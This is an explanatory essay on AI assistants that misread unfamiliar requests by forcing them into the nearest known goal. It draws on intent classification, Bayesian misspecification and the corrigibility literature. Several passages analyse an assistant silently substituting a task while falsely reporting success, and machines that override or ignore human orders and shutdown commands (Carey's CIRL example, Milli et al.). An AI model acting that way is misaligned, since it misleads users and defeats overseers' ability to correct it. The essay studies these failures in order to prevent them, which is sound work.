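# Misreading users by forcing unfamiliar requests into the nearest known goal

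## What it means to force a request into a list of known goals

Many AI assistants work out what a user wants by choosing from a limited set of known goals. Developers may have listed these goals, or the goals may follow from the assistant's training and available tools. Users seldom know the limits of this set, so they also ask for things outside it. The assistant may then treat the request as the nearest goal it knows and carry out that goal. This matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because an assistant can work exactly as its developers built it and still do something its user never wanted.

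An airline's travel assistant might recognise only three goals: cancel a booking, change a date and choose a seat. A user writes, "I can't fly on Friday. Please pass my ticket to my sister." None of the three goals covers a transfer, but people who can't fly usually want to cancel, and the message resembles a cancellation more than a date change or a seat choice. So the assistant classifies it as a cancellation with a probability of, say, 90 per cent, cancels the ticket and replies "All done!", which leads the user to believe that her sister is flying on Friday.

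This failure has several parts, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. The misreading occurs when the assistant chooses "cancel a booking" for a request about something else. On its own, this does little harm. If the assistant had replied "Shall I cancel your Friday booking?", the user would have written back that she didn't want that.

An assistant that assigns a high probability, such as 90 per cent, to a goal the user does not have has confidently misread the user. The high number causes a further problem, because designers often use it to decide when an assistant should abstain (decline, or ask first, instead of acting on its reading). *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, describes the typical method, in which the model abstains if its confidence score falls below some threshold. A misreading at 90 per cent passes that check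 as easily as a correct reading with the same score.

The cancellation loses the user her ticket, and the message hides it from her. Silent substitution means carrying out a different task, usually a more familiar one, without telling the user. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a question and write up the answer, sorts agents' replies to incomplete queries by whether the agent asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed a gap. Only the last counts as silent here. An agent that said "I took this as a cancellation and have cancelled your ticket" would be substituting a task, but not silently. The message might come too late to save the seat, but the user could at least ring the airline.

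Silent substitution can happen even when the assistant understands the request. A more capable assistant might understand that the user wants a transfer, find that it has no tool for one, cancel her ticket, buy a new one in her sister's name at today's price, and report that the sister is booked. Silent substitution is also different from a mild refusal. Wen and colleagues class ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention.

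People misread one another in a similar way. Abbaschian's (2026) conceptual review, *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, draws on the linguistic hypothesis that listeners prioritise the meanings most familiar to them, which may not be the ones the speaker intended. In conversation, people can stop to sort out a problem in what they have said or understood, which is known as repair. Abbaschian cites a finding that someone starts a repair roughly once every 1.4 minutes. A user who is told "All done!" has no reason to start one. The result is what Abbaschian calls an undetected misunderstanding, in which neither party recognises that the meaning received differs from the meaning sent.

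### How an intent classifier reaches its choice

The travel assistant's program is an intent classifier. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, define its job as identifying which of "a fixed set of actions" the user wishes to take. Developers draw up the set, collect example sentences for each goal ("move me to Sunday" for a date change, "something by the window" for a seat) and train a model on them. When a new message arrives, the program does the following:

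1. It converts the text into numbers that represent the words and, in better systems, something of their meaning.
2. From those numbers the model computes a score for each goal on the list. Most systems then rescale the scores so that they add up to one and treat them as probabilities.
3. The program takes the goal with the highest score and starts the action that goes with it.

No step checks whether the message fits any goal on the list. The rescaling makes this worse because it divides all the probability among the known goals and leaves none for anything else. *DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) gives this as the reason a classifier's usual final layer cannot reject an input. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, makes the same point by describing how the classifier divides the entire range of possible inputs, including regions from which it has never seen an example, among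 a fixed number of classes.

This design rests on the closed-world assumption, which for an assistant means assuming that every request expresses one of the known goals. The term comes from work on databases. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977; book chapter 1978) gives the example of an airline database. If the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not. The inference holds only if, in Reiter's words, "there are no gaps in our knowledge".

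The condition is reasonable for a timetable, because an airline knows all of its own flights. But it doesn't know everything its passengers may want, and the classifier is built as if the list of goals were just as complete. A missing flight leads to the answer "no", which is at worst a disappointment. When a goal is missing, the program assigns the request to one of the remaining goals, so the user gets an action where she should have got a "no".

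A system can act on the assumption even if nobody has written it down. In his 1978 survey *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter observed that many language-understanding systems had default assumptions built into their reasoning code but not stated explicitly in the knowledge they reasoned about. The travel assistant's developers may likewise know that passengers ask for all sorts of things, but they built the assumption into the program's last step, which always picks the goal with the highest score.

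Larson and colleagues call requests beyond the supported goals "out-of-scope" and consider them inevitable, since most users don't fully know what a system can do. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, give the example of a chatbot trained to recognise "book flight" and "check weather" when a user asks it to play music. A classifier trained under the closed-world assumption will assign the new request to one of its existing classes.

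### Unfamiliar requests and underspecified ones

A request is unfamiliar when its true goal is not among the assistant's known goals. An unfamiliar request can still seem ordinary to any phone user, such as "Create a contact labeled mom", one of the out-of-scope queries that Larson and colleagues collected. Unfamiliarity depends on the assistant as much as on the request. If the airline's developers added "transfer a ticket" to the list, with enough examples to train on, the message about the sister would become familiar.

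An underspecified request leaves open which of several goals the user has in mind, and all of those goals may be known. For example, a user who tells a travel assistant "I need to change my Friday booking" may want another day or another seat. The assistant can do either but can't tell from the request which one the user wants, so it should ask, "A different date or a different seat?" One of the two answers is right, and the assistant can act once the user gives it.

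If the assistant asks the user with the ticket the same kind of question, "Would you like to cancel, change the date or choose a seat?", none of the options is right. She may give up, or she may pick "cancel" because she guesses that a transfer has to start that way, and her reply then confirms the misreading. A "none of these" button would prevent the wrong action, but the assistant still wouldn't know what she wants. An open question such as "What should happen to the ticket?" would get the answer "My sister should have it", but the classifier would still score that answer against the same three goals.

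A formula for the value of a question makes the difference exact. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, study assistants that receive requests with information missing and must guess or ask. Their example is a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more. Let *B*(*h*) stand for the benefit the user can expect if the assistant picks the best outcome open to it, judging by a conversation *h*. In these terms, M R and colleagues define the value of asking a question *a* as

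$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[B(h,a,o)\right] - B(h)$$

where *o* is the user's answer and *B*(*h*, *a*, *o*) is the same quantity once the conversation includes the question and the answer. The left-hand term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The right-hand term is the best it can expect without asking. A question is worth asking when the answer might change which outcome is best.

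With "I need to change my Friday booking", the answer can do that. With the ticket, the assistant can only cancel, change the date, choose a seat or do nothing. No answer adds a transfer to those options, so at best a question can move the assistant from cancelling to doing nothing. The assistant would struggle to foresee even that benefit, because it has to estimate the question's value from its own beliefs, in which a cancellation has a probability of 90 per cent and a transfer has zero.

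Papers define "underspecified" differently. *LHAW* (2026), which builds long tasks with deliberate gaps in their instructions, uses the word only for requests that lack information the agent needs to succeed. It uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings, each of which may have a complete answer. This section groups the two together because in both cases the assistant could do the job if it had the missing information. Most of the recent studies of when assistants ask questions use requests like these, so applying their results to unfamiliar requests requires some care.

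*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can withhold a prediction, distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the model cannot reliably predict the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. For an assistant, ambiguity rejection means abstaining because several known goals fit the request, as with the vague request to change a booking. Novelty rejection means abstaining because no known goal fits, as with the ticket transfer.

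An assistant may also understand a request and turn it down. Suppose someone asks the travel assistant to cancel a colleague's booking so that the colleague misses a meeting. The goal is on the list and the request is clear, but the assistant should decline because cancelling would harm the colleague. Wen and colleagues distinguish such cases in their survey, with separate measures for whether a query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. Or suppose that the airline forbids transfers and a better assistant tells the user so. She does not get what she asked for, but the assistant has understood her, and she still has her ticket while she decides what to do. All of these cases can end with "Sorry, I can't do that", so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how well an assistant recognises unfamiliar requests.

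### Two opposite errors

The obvious fix is to give the classifier one more possible output. Shu and colleagues define the task as choosing among *m* + 1 outputs, where *m* is the number of known classes and the extra output is "rejection". The travel assistant could then label the ticket transfer as "rejection", reply that it can't do this, and pass the user to a member of staff.

Allowing the assistant to abstain introduces a new error, false rejection, in which it abstains on a request it would have handled correctly. For example, a user writes "Could you shift me to Saturday?", and the assistant, which has seen few examples with the word "shift", answers that it can't help. The opposite error is wrong action, in which the assistant acts on a goal the user does not have. An assistant can eliminate either error by making more of the other, so a sensible rule for abstaining has to weigh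 the harm each one does.

Larson and colleagues consider a wrong action more serious than a needless fallback message. A false match gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a fallback message prompts her to try again or tells her what the system can do. This ranking seems right when the system might cancel a ticket by mistake. It is less obvious when the mistake is a seat choice that takes one click to undo, or when a user has rephrased a simple date change three times and got the same apology each time.

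### Assistants without a written list

The travel assistant chooses from a readable list of three labels, while general-purpose assistants built on large language models have no such list and produce text. Such a model could presumably restate the user's request correctly, including the part about the sister, and explain that many airlines do not allow it. The question is whether these assistants still force unfamiliar requests into familiar goals.

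Language models may force requests into known goals less often, since a system that can describe a ticket transfer does not have to mistake it for something else. But they may still make the error. A language model connected to the airline's three tools can talk about a transfer but can still only cancel, change a date or choose a seat. Its training may also have contained so many cancellations that it treats similar requests as cancellations. Either of these would amount to a set of known goals that nobody wrote down, which would make the error harder to study. An observer can compare a request with the travel assistant's list and see that the goal is missing. When a language model cancels the ticket, the observer cannot easily tell whether the model did not grasp the true goal or had it available and chose another.

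## What theory says when the true goal is missing from the list

The travel assistant read the message about the sister as a cancellation with high confidence, although none of its goals fitted the message. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows where such confidence can come from. A program that follows the rule starts with a prior for each goal, which is the probability it gives the goal before the user writes anything. It also needs a likelihood for each goal, which is the probability that a user with that goal would write these particular words. It multiplies prior by likelihood and then normalises, which means dividing each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one:

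$$P(g \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(w \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here *w* stands for the user's words and *g* for a goal, and the sum runs over the known goals only.

In an invented example, the three goals have equal priors, and the words have a likelihood of 0.001 under "cancel a booking" and 0.0001 under each of the other two. "Cancel" then has a posterior probability of 0.001 / 0.0012, or 83 per cent. If all three likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, practically nobody with any of the three goals would write such a message, but "cancel" would still get 83 per cent because the factor of a thousand divides out. The 83 per cent measures how much better "cancel" explains the words than the other two goals do, not whether it explains them well.

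A classifier that computes scores instead of likelihoods has the same problem. Its usual last step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The problem also occurs outside text. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* that when someone steers a robot arm towards an unlisted goal, her movements are unlikely under every listed goal, yet normalising can still give one of those goals a high probability.

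### Adding a "none of these" hypothesis

In these terms, a "rejection" output is one more hypothesis in the sum. If "none of these" has a prior of 5 per cent, the three known goals share the other 95 per cent equally, and the words have a likelihood of 0.01 when the user wants something else, then the posterior probability is about 57 per cent for "none of these" and about 36 per cent for "cancel". The absolute size of the likelihoods now matters too, as the last column shows.

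| Goal | Known goals only | With "none of these" | With "none of these", known likelihoods 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking | 83% | 36% | 0.06% |
| Change a date | 8% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Choose a seat | 8% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| None of these | not available | 57% | 99.9% |

The repair depends heavily on the likelihood of 0.01 under "none of these". If it were 0.001, the same as under "cancel", "none of these" would get only 12 per cent and "cancel" would be back at 74 per cent. The right figure is hard to determine. People who want to cancel say a fairly small number of things, but a person who wants "none of these" may be asking about a transfer, a dog in the cabin or a lost umbrella. A hypothesis that covers all of these has to spread its probability thinly, so it will usually give any exact sentence a lower likelihood than "cancel" does. A likelihood of 0.01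 makes sense only if the program uses a coarser feature than the exact words, such as whether the user wants something to go to another person. One unfamiliar request in a hundred might well have that feature, compared with one cancellation in a thousand.

The developers could estimate such figures from a collection of unfamiliar requests, but the estimates would be good only for the kinds of request they had thought to collect. Another option is a deliberately vague background model. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes one for a robot arm that learns a person's preferences from her pushes. If a push concerns something the robot represents, such as the arm's height above the table, its likelihood depends on her preferences. If it concerns something else, the model treats its effect as random variation around the arm's current path,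 independent of her preferences. The robot weighs the two explanations, and if it is certain that the push was about something else, it doesn't change its beliefs about her preferences. To tell the cases apart, though, it needs sample pushes that the researchers have already labelled, so someone still has to supply examples of input that the robot can't interpret.

### Why more evidence can make the error worse

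If the true goal is missing from the list, a longer conversation can make the assistant more confident in a wrong one. Suppose the assistant notes whether each message mentions a relative, and that 20 per cent of messages from people who are cancelling do so (perhaps because somebody has fallen ill), against 10 per cent from people who are changing a date or choosing a seat. Each mention of the sister then doubles the odds of "cancel" against each of the other goals. After ten such messages, odds that started even have reached 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and "cancel" has a probability of 99.8 per cent.

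Suppose also that 80 per cent of messages from people who want to transfer a ticket mention a relative. The same ten messages then favour a transfer over a cancellation by 4 to 1 each, or more than a million to one combined. The assistant never makes this comparison because it has no hypothesis about transfers. The user keeps mentioning her sister because she wants her sister to have the ticket. Each mention makes the assistant surer that it should cancel.

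Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where belief ends up in general when the truth may be excluded. Under certain conditions it settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth among those available, where closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *p* gives the true probabilities of the possible observations and *f* gives the probabilities under some hypothesis, the divergence is

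$$D(p \,\|\, f) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{f(x)}$$

It is zero when the hypothesis predicts the observations perfectly, and it grows as the hypothesis gives lower probabilities to things that often happen. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has a short argument for why this is the right measure. Each observation changes the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses *A* and *B*, and over many observations the average change approaches

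$$D(p \,\|\, f_B) - D(p \,\|\, f_A)$$

If *A* is closer to the truth than *B*, this value is positive, so the odds in favour of *A* keep growing. This happens even if *A* is false.

In the ticket example, the divergence from the truth, using natural logarithms, is 0.83 for "cancel" and 1.36 for each of the other goals. The difference is 0.53, so an average message multiplies the odds for "cancel" by about 1.7. Ten typical messages from this user, eight of which mention her sister, give odds of about 200 to 1. The odds reach 1,024 to 1 only if all ten messages favor "cancel", but in either case they grow without limit as she sends more messages.

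How far this result applies to an assistant depends on its conditions. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) states it for independent observations that all come from the same distribution, with belief converging on a single hypothesis when exactly one is closest. When several are equally close, Berk showed by example that belief need not converge. If transfers resembled cancellations and date changes equally well on average, the odds would shift back and forth by chance, and the assistant could be nearly certain of one goal at one time and of the other later. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which concentration on the closest hypothesis needs further assumptions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result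 to much richer sets of hypotheses, with conditions on the size of the set and on the prior. Few of these additional conditions are needed for a list of three goals.

The independence assumption is a bigger worry. Ten messages from one user about one sister are related, so a program that treats them as independent evidence will become overconfident even when the true goal is on its list. Most requests also consist of only one or a few messages, which is too few for the program's beliefs to settle. Berk's theorem therefore doesn't predict what an assistant will do with a particular request. It does rule out the general hope that a system that reasons correctly from its assumptions will discover, given enough evidence, that its list was incomplete. The true goal started with a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero.

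### Confidence far from the training data

In the ticket example, "cancel" scored highest because the message resembled a cancellation. A message that resembles nothing on the list might fit all three goals equally badly. Each goal would then get about 33 per cent, and a confidence threshold would catch the message. Whether that happens depends on how the classifier computes its scores.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of neural network does the reverse. A ReLU is a simple unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Take any input *x*, which is a list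 of numbers, and multiply it by a larger and larger factor α. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α. Because the softmax exponentiates those gaps, for almost every *x* there is some class *k* for which

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where *f*ₖ is the score for class *k* and the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the scores gives the winner 88 per cent, and a gap of 20 gives it more than 99.9999 per cent. The proof needs one mild condition, that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region.

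The theorem can't be applied to the travel assistant as it stands, because it concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum, and a request such as "pass my ticket to my sister" can't be scaled up indefinitely either. Their experiments are more useful here. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and measured the average probability it gave to its top choice. This was 95 per cent for new photographs of the ten kinds, 80 per cent for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten, and 83 per cent for random noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95 per cent of the photographs of the ten kinds would also have accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

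High confidence on strange inputs depends on the network's design, and some designs don't produce it. Hein and colleagues also analysed a network whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, the network gives each of *K* classes a probability close to 1/*K*. This would improve the travel assistant, because a three-way tie falls below any sensible confidence threshold. But a vague request can also produce a tie, so a tie would be a reason to abstain without showing whether it makes sense to ask "A different date or a different seat?"

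Hein and colleagues then tried to train the network to be less confident on unfamiliar images. During training they mixed in noise images, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. The network stayed as accurate as before on the original ten classes. Its average confidence fell from 83 to 10 per cent on noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and from 80 to 26 per cent on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, it stayed at 76 per cent. This is discouraging for estimating a "none of these" likelihood from artificial examples, because an unfamiliar request usually resembles familiar ones much more than it resembles noise. Modelling the known inputs directly and flagging improbable ones may not work either. Hein and colleagues considered this less promising because other researchers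 had found that such models confidently accepted inputs of the wrong kind.

### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer

A wrong guess matters less if the user can correct it. One influential line of work in AI alignment tries to make machines accept correction by having them be uncertain about what the user wants, so it depends on where the machine's probabilities come from.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her, where *U* may be negative. It can bypass her and act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or tell her what it intends and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

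Suppose that she always decides correctly. She then allows the action when it would help her and stops it when it would harm her, so waiting keeps the benefits and removes the harms. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The robot's expected gain from waiting for the person's decision is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. The robot has no special rule about obeying. It waits because her decision gives it information about what she wants.

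For the travel assistant, asking "Shall I cancel your Friday booking?" corresponds to waiting. Suppose a cancellation is worth 10 to a user who wants one and −20 to a user who doesn't. If the assistant gives "cancel" a probability of 83 per cent, it expects 5 from acting at once and 8.3 from asking, so it asks. After the ten messages about the sister, it gives "cancel" a probability of 99.8 per cent. It then expects 9.94 from acting and 9.98 from asking, so the advantage of asking has shrunk to 0.04. Even a small drawback, such as the time the user spends answering, would outweigh that.

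The incentive to ask can also turn negative if people make mistakes. If users answer the question wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the assistant still does better to ask at 83 per cent confidence (7.75 against 5). At 99.8 per cent, asking has an expected loss of 0.46 because, by the assistant's estimate, a mistaken "no" is much more likely than a sincere one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right not to ask. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. They also warn that a robot overconfident in its estimates will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

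The incentive to wait, like the value of a question, depends on the robot's own beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a restatement of the model, states this explicitly, giving the robot a "subjective belief distribution" over the action's value. The original game assumes that this belief matches the real distribution of what humans want, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a wrong model to future work. In the ticket example, the belief is wrong. The assistant calculates a gain of 0.04 from asking, but the user does not want a cancellation, so the question is worth 20 to her.

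### How the reason to defer fails

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that infers what a human cares about from a series of orders, then does whatever its estimate favours, even if the human ordered something else. If its model is right, this robot has an advantage over one that always obeys, because people sometimes order things that don't serve their own preferences. The best possible version never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better whenever the human is less than perfectly rational.

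The model describes preferences as weights on features. For a flight these might be the price, the date, the seat and the name of the person travelling. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose lists of features were too short or too long. The two mistakes had very different effects:

- Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could end up doing worse for the human than a robot that simply followed orders.
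- Robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct list, and still reached the full advantage in the long run.

A longer list still contains the true goal and gives the robot more ways to explain an order. With a shorter list, the robot treats orders that reflect a missing feature as mistakes or as evidence about the remaining features. In the extreme case, no weights on the known features would make the order the best choice, and Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind will never follow such an order.

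The travel assistant could easily receive an instruction that none of its three listed goals explains. Suppose it tells the user that it is about to cancel her booking, and she replies "Leave my booking as it is" because she means to ring the airline about her sister. A person who wants to cancel, change a date or choose a seat wants the booking to change in some way, so none of these goals makes leaving it alone the best choice. An assistant that trusts its list therefore has to treat her reply as an error, even though the reply should stop it from cancelling.

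*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a precise example of the failure using a small game. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. The machine in the game can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the human knows which case applies. In 90 per cent of games, the machine has the right reward function and is unsure only about which case applies. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

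With the sign error, the machine prefers the risky action in both cases its model includes. The human's orders can't change this, because they only indicate which case applies. In 5 per cent of games the error coincides with the bad case and the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however well she plays. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to follow it.

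Carey compares this with a machine that must shut down when told to, whatever it has inferred. The human can then order the safe action and, if the machine disobeys, order a shutdown. This earns 1 when the reward function is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. The earlier theorems about deference don't contradict the result, because they apply only when the machine has correct beliefs about the human's reward.

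A sign error is a different mistake from an incomplete list, but it has the same effect on deference. The faulty machine is uncertain and has the right prior over the two cases, but it has no hypothesis in which the risky action does harm, so it treats its uncertainty as a choice between a good outcome and a better one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this readiness to override people is "a feature", as Milli and colleagues argue, or "a bug", as Carey does. The two sides largely have different situations in mind. Overriding a mistaken order helps the user if the machine's hypotheses include what she wants. If they don't, the machine can't tell a mistaken order from a correct one.

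### Whether a longer list or a check on fit restores deference

A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that the problem is the narrow list, not the principle. If the machine had more hypotheses, or checked whether any of them fit, it should again have a reason to defer.

In the ticket example, "none of these" has a probability of 57 per cent and "cancel" has 36 per cent. Cancelling at once has an expected value of about −9, while asking is worth 3.6, or 2.8 if users answer wrongly 5 per cent of the time, so the assistant asks. The extra hypothesis also changes the effect of repeated evidence. Suppose the assistant assumes only that a user who wants something unlisted has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning a relative in any given message. This is a poor description of people who want to transfer tickets, but it is closer to the truth than "cancel" is. After ten mentions of the sister,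 "none of these" is about 1,500 times as likely as "cancel". Berk's theorem now helps the user, because under the closest available hypothesis the assistant should not act.

A "none of these" option works less well when the missing goal looks like a known one. Suppose a user wants to give up her Friday seat but keep its value as credit for a later flight, which the assistant can't arrange. She writes much as a person cancelling would, and mentions a relative in two of her eight messages. On that evidence, the odds favor "cancel" over "none of these" by 17 to 1. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this limit in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, where they use a check on fit called situational confidence. A robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the hypotheses it has, and treat the remaining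 mismatch as noise.

They add that this becomes more likely as the set of hypotheses grows more expressive, so the two remedies partly work against each other. A longer list leaves out fewer goals, but it also contains more goals that resemble the missing ones, and each of these makes the list look complete. Bobu and colleagues think only much more input from the person can solve this, since each piece may fit some hypothesis even when no single hypothesis fits them all. A robot that someone corrects every day may collect enough input, but an assistant that cancels a ticket after one message will not.

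A longer list of goals also fails if the machine is wrong about what the user could have said, because a choice is informative only in comparison with the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more.

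The same thing could happen to a travel assistant even after its developers complete its list of goals by adding "transfer a ticket". The assistant shows the user four buttons, but her phone doesn't display the "transfer" button. She presses "cancel" because it seems the nearest option. The assistant assumes she saw all four buttons, so it takes her choice as strong evidence against a transfer and cancels the ticket.

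Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in small grid worlds, where a robot infers a simulated human's preferences from a route she demonstrates. The robot's set of possible preferences always included the true ones, but it could be wrong about which routes she could choose. Some of these errors made the robot too confident and others made it too cautious. The most harmful type of error occurred when the human's actual options and the robot's model of them each included routes the other lacked, and the best route was only in the robot's model. The human might then choose the least bad of several poor routes, and the robot, comparing it only with better ones, would infer that she wanted to walk through lava. The average loss for this type of error was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar types, although a few extreme cases account for much of the difference.

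They suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had many options, but their own results give some reason for caution. In a further test, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That one extra route produced a loss of 0.67. The assistant with the hidden button also goes wrong by assuming too many options. So it is safer to include extra entries in the list of goals, where Milli and colleagues found that they do little harm, than in the list of things the user might have said.

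Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should obey every order at first, while it checks whether its model of the human's preferences fits. For each order, the robot infers the preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If the model includes the right features, it almost always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing and that the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a robot that ran this check on the first ten orders did better than one that skipped the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

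Carey answers with the example of a machine that can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. It watches the human repeatedly choose the better action, predicts every choice correctly in its own terms, and passes the check. When it starts acting for itself, it performs the worse action every time. A travel assistant would have the same problem if its records described both cancelling a ticket and transferring it to a relative as "seat released". It could watch airline staff transfer a hundred tickets, correctly predict "seat released" each time, and then cancel the next one. The check can't detect the error because it compares the machine's predictions with the machine's own description of events, which doesn't distinguish the two actions.

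Carey also doubts that designers could make the list broad enough. A machine that relied only on uncertainty for safety would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much uncertainty also makes a system underperform, and suggests experiments with other ways of keeping systems open to correction.

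Carey's preferred alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for its developers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is wrong about the user. The machine must also have no incentive to bypass the module, and Carey shows that simple adjustments to the reward don't reliably ensure this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can guarantee all the standard requirements for accepting correction across a class of problems in which the agent can be switched off or can tamper with its own reward. It therefore also keeps safety objectives separate from the task, and gives them strict priority.

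For the travel assistant, the equivalent would be a fixed rule that it never cancels a ticket without a "yes" from the user and always stops when she says "stop". This rule doesn't depend on the list of goals, so it still works when a goal is missing, and it would have saved the ticket. A rule that only made the assistant stop when told to would protect her less, because she would have to notice that something was going wrong, and she may not if the assistant silently substitutes another goal for hers.

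## What theory says about refusing too much and acting wrongly

If the travel assistant asked users to confirm every seat choice and date change, as well as every cancellation, many people would find it quicker to ring the airline. It therefore needs a rule for deciding when it is sure enough to act without asking.

### When to act, ask or decline

The standard rule goes back to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for a classifier that pays nothing for a correct answer, 1 for an error and a fixed amount *c* for abstaining. If the most probable goal has probability *p*, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so acting is cheaper than abstaining when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. If an error costs *L* instead of 1, the condition becomes

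$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose asking a question does the user 0.2 units of harm, in time and effort, and a wrong seat choice does 1 unit. The travel assistant should then choose a seat without asking if it is more than 80 per cent sure. If a wrong cancellation is irreversible and does 50 units of harm, the assistant should cancel without asking only if it is more than 99.6 per cent sure. It was 90 per cent sure of "cancel" when the user wrote about her sister. At that confidence, it should go ahead with a seat choice but ask before a cancellation.

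The program only needs to know whether *p* is above the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 80 per cent, 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision. They also assume that abstaining is less than half as bad as an error, since otherwise the classifier would sometimes act on an answer more likely to be wrong than right.

These thresholds assume that a question always resolves the matter. If it did, the assistant would never decline a request as long as the penalty for declining was above 0.2. Suppose instead that a question can fail, that the assistant then declines, and that declining carries a penalty of 0.5 because the user has to ring the airline. A question that offers the known goals can succeed only if the user's goal is among them. If the probability of this is *s*, the expected penalty for asking is 0.2 + 0.5(1 − *s*), which is less than 0.5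 when *s* is above 40 per cent.

The table applies these costs to four requests. The probabilities for the ticket transfer come from the assistant with a "none of these" hypothesis, and the rest are invented.

| Request | Best goal | Any known goal | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Something by the window, please" | 95% | 98% | **0.05** | 0.21 | 0.5 |
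| "I need to change my Friday booking" | 52% | 98% | 0.48 | **0.21** | 0.5 |
| "Please pass my ticket to my sister" | 36% | 43% | 32 | **0.48** | 0.5 |
| "Did anyone hand in my umbrella?" | 4% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.65 | **0.5** |

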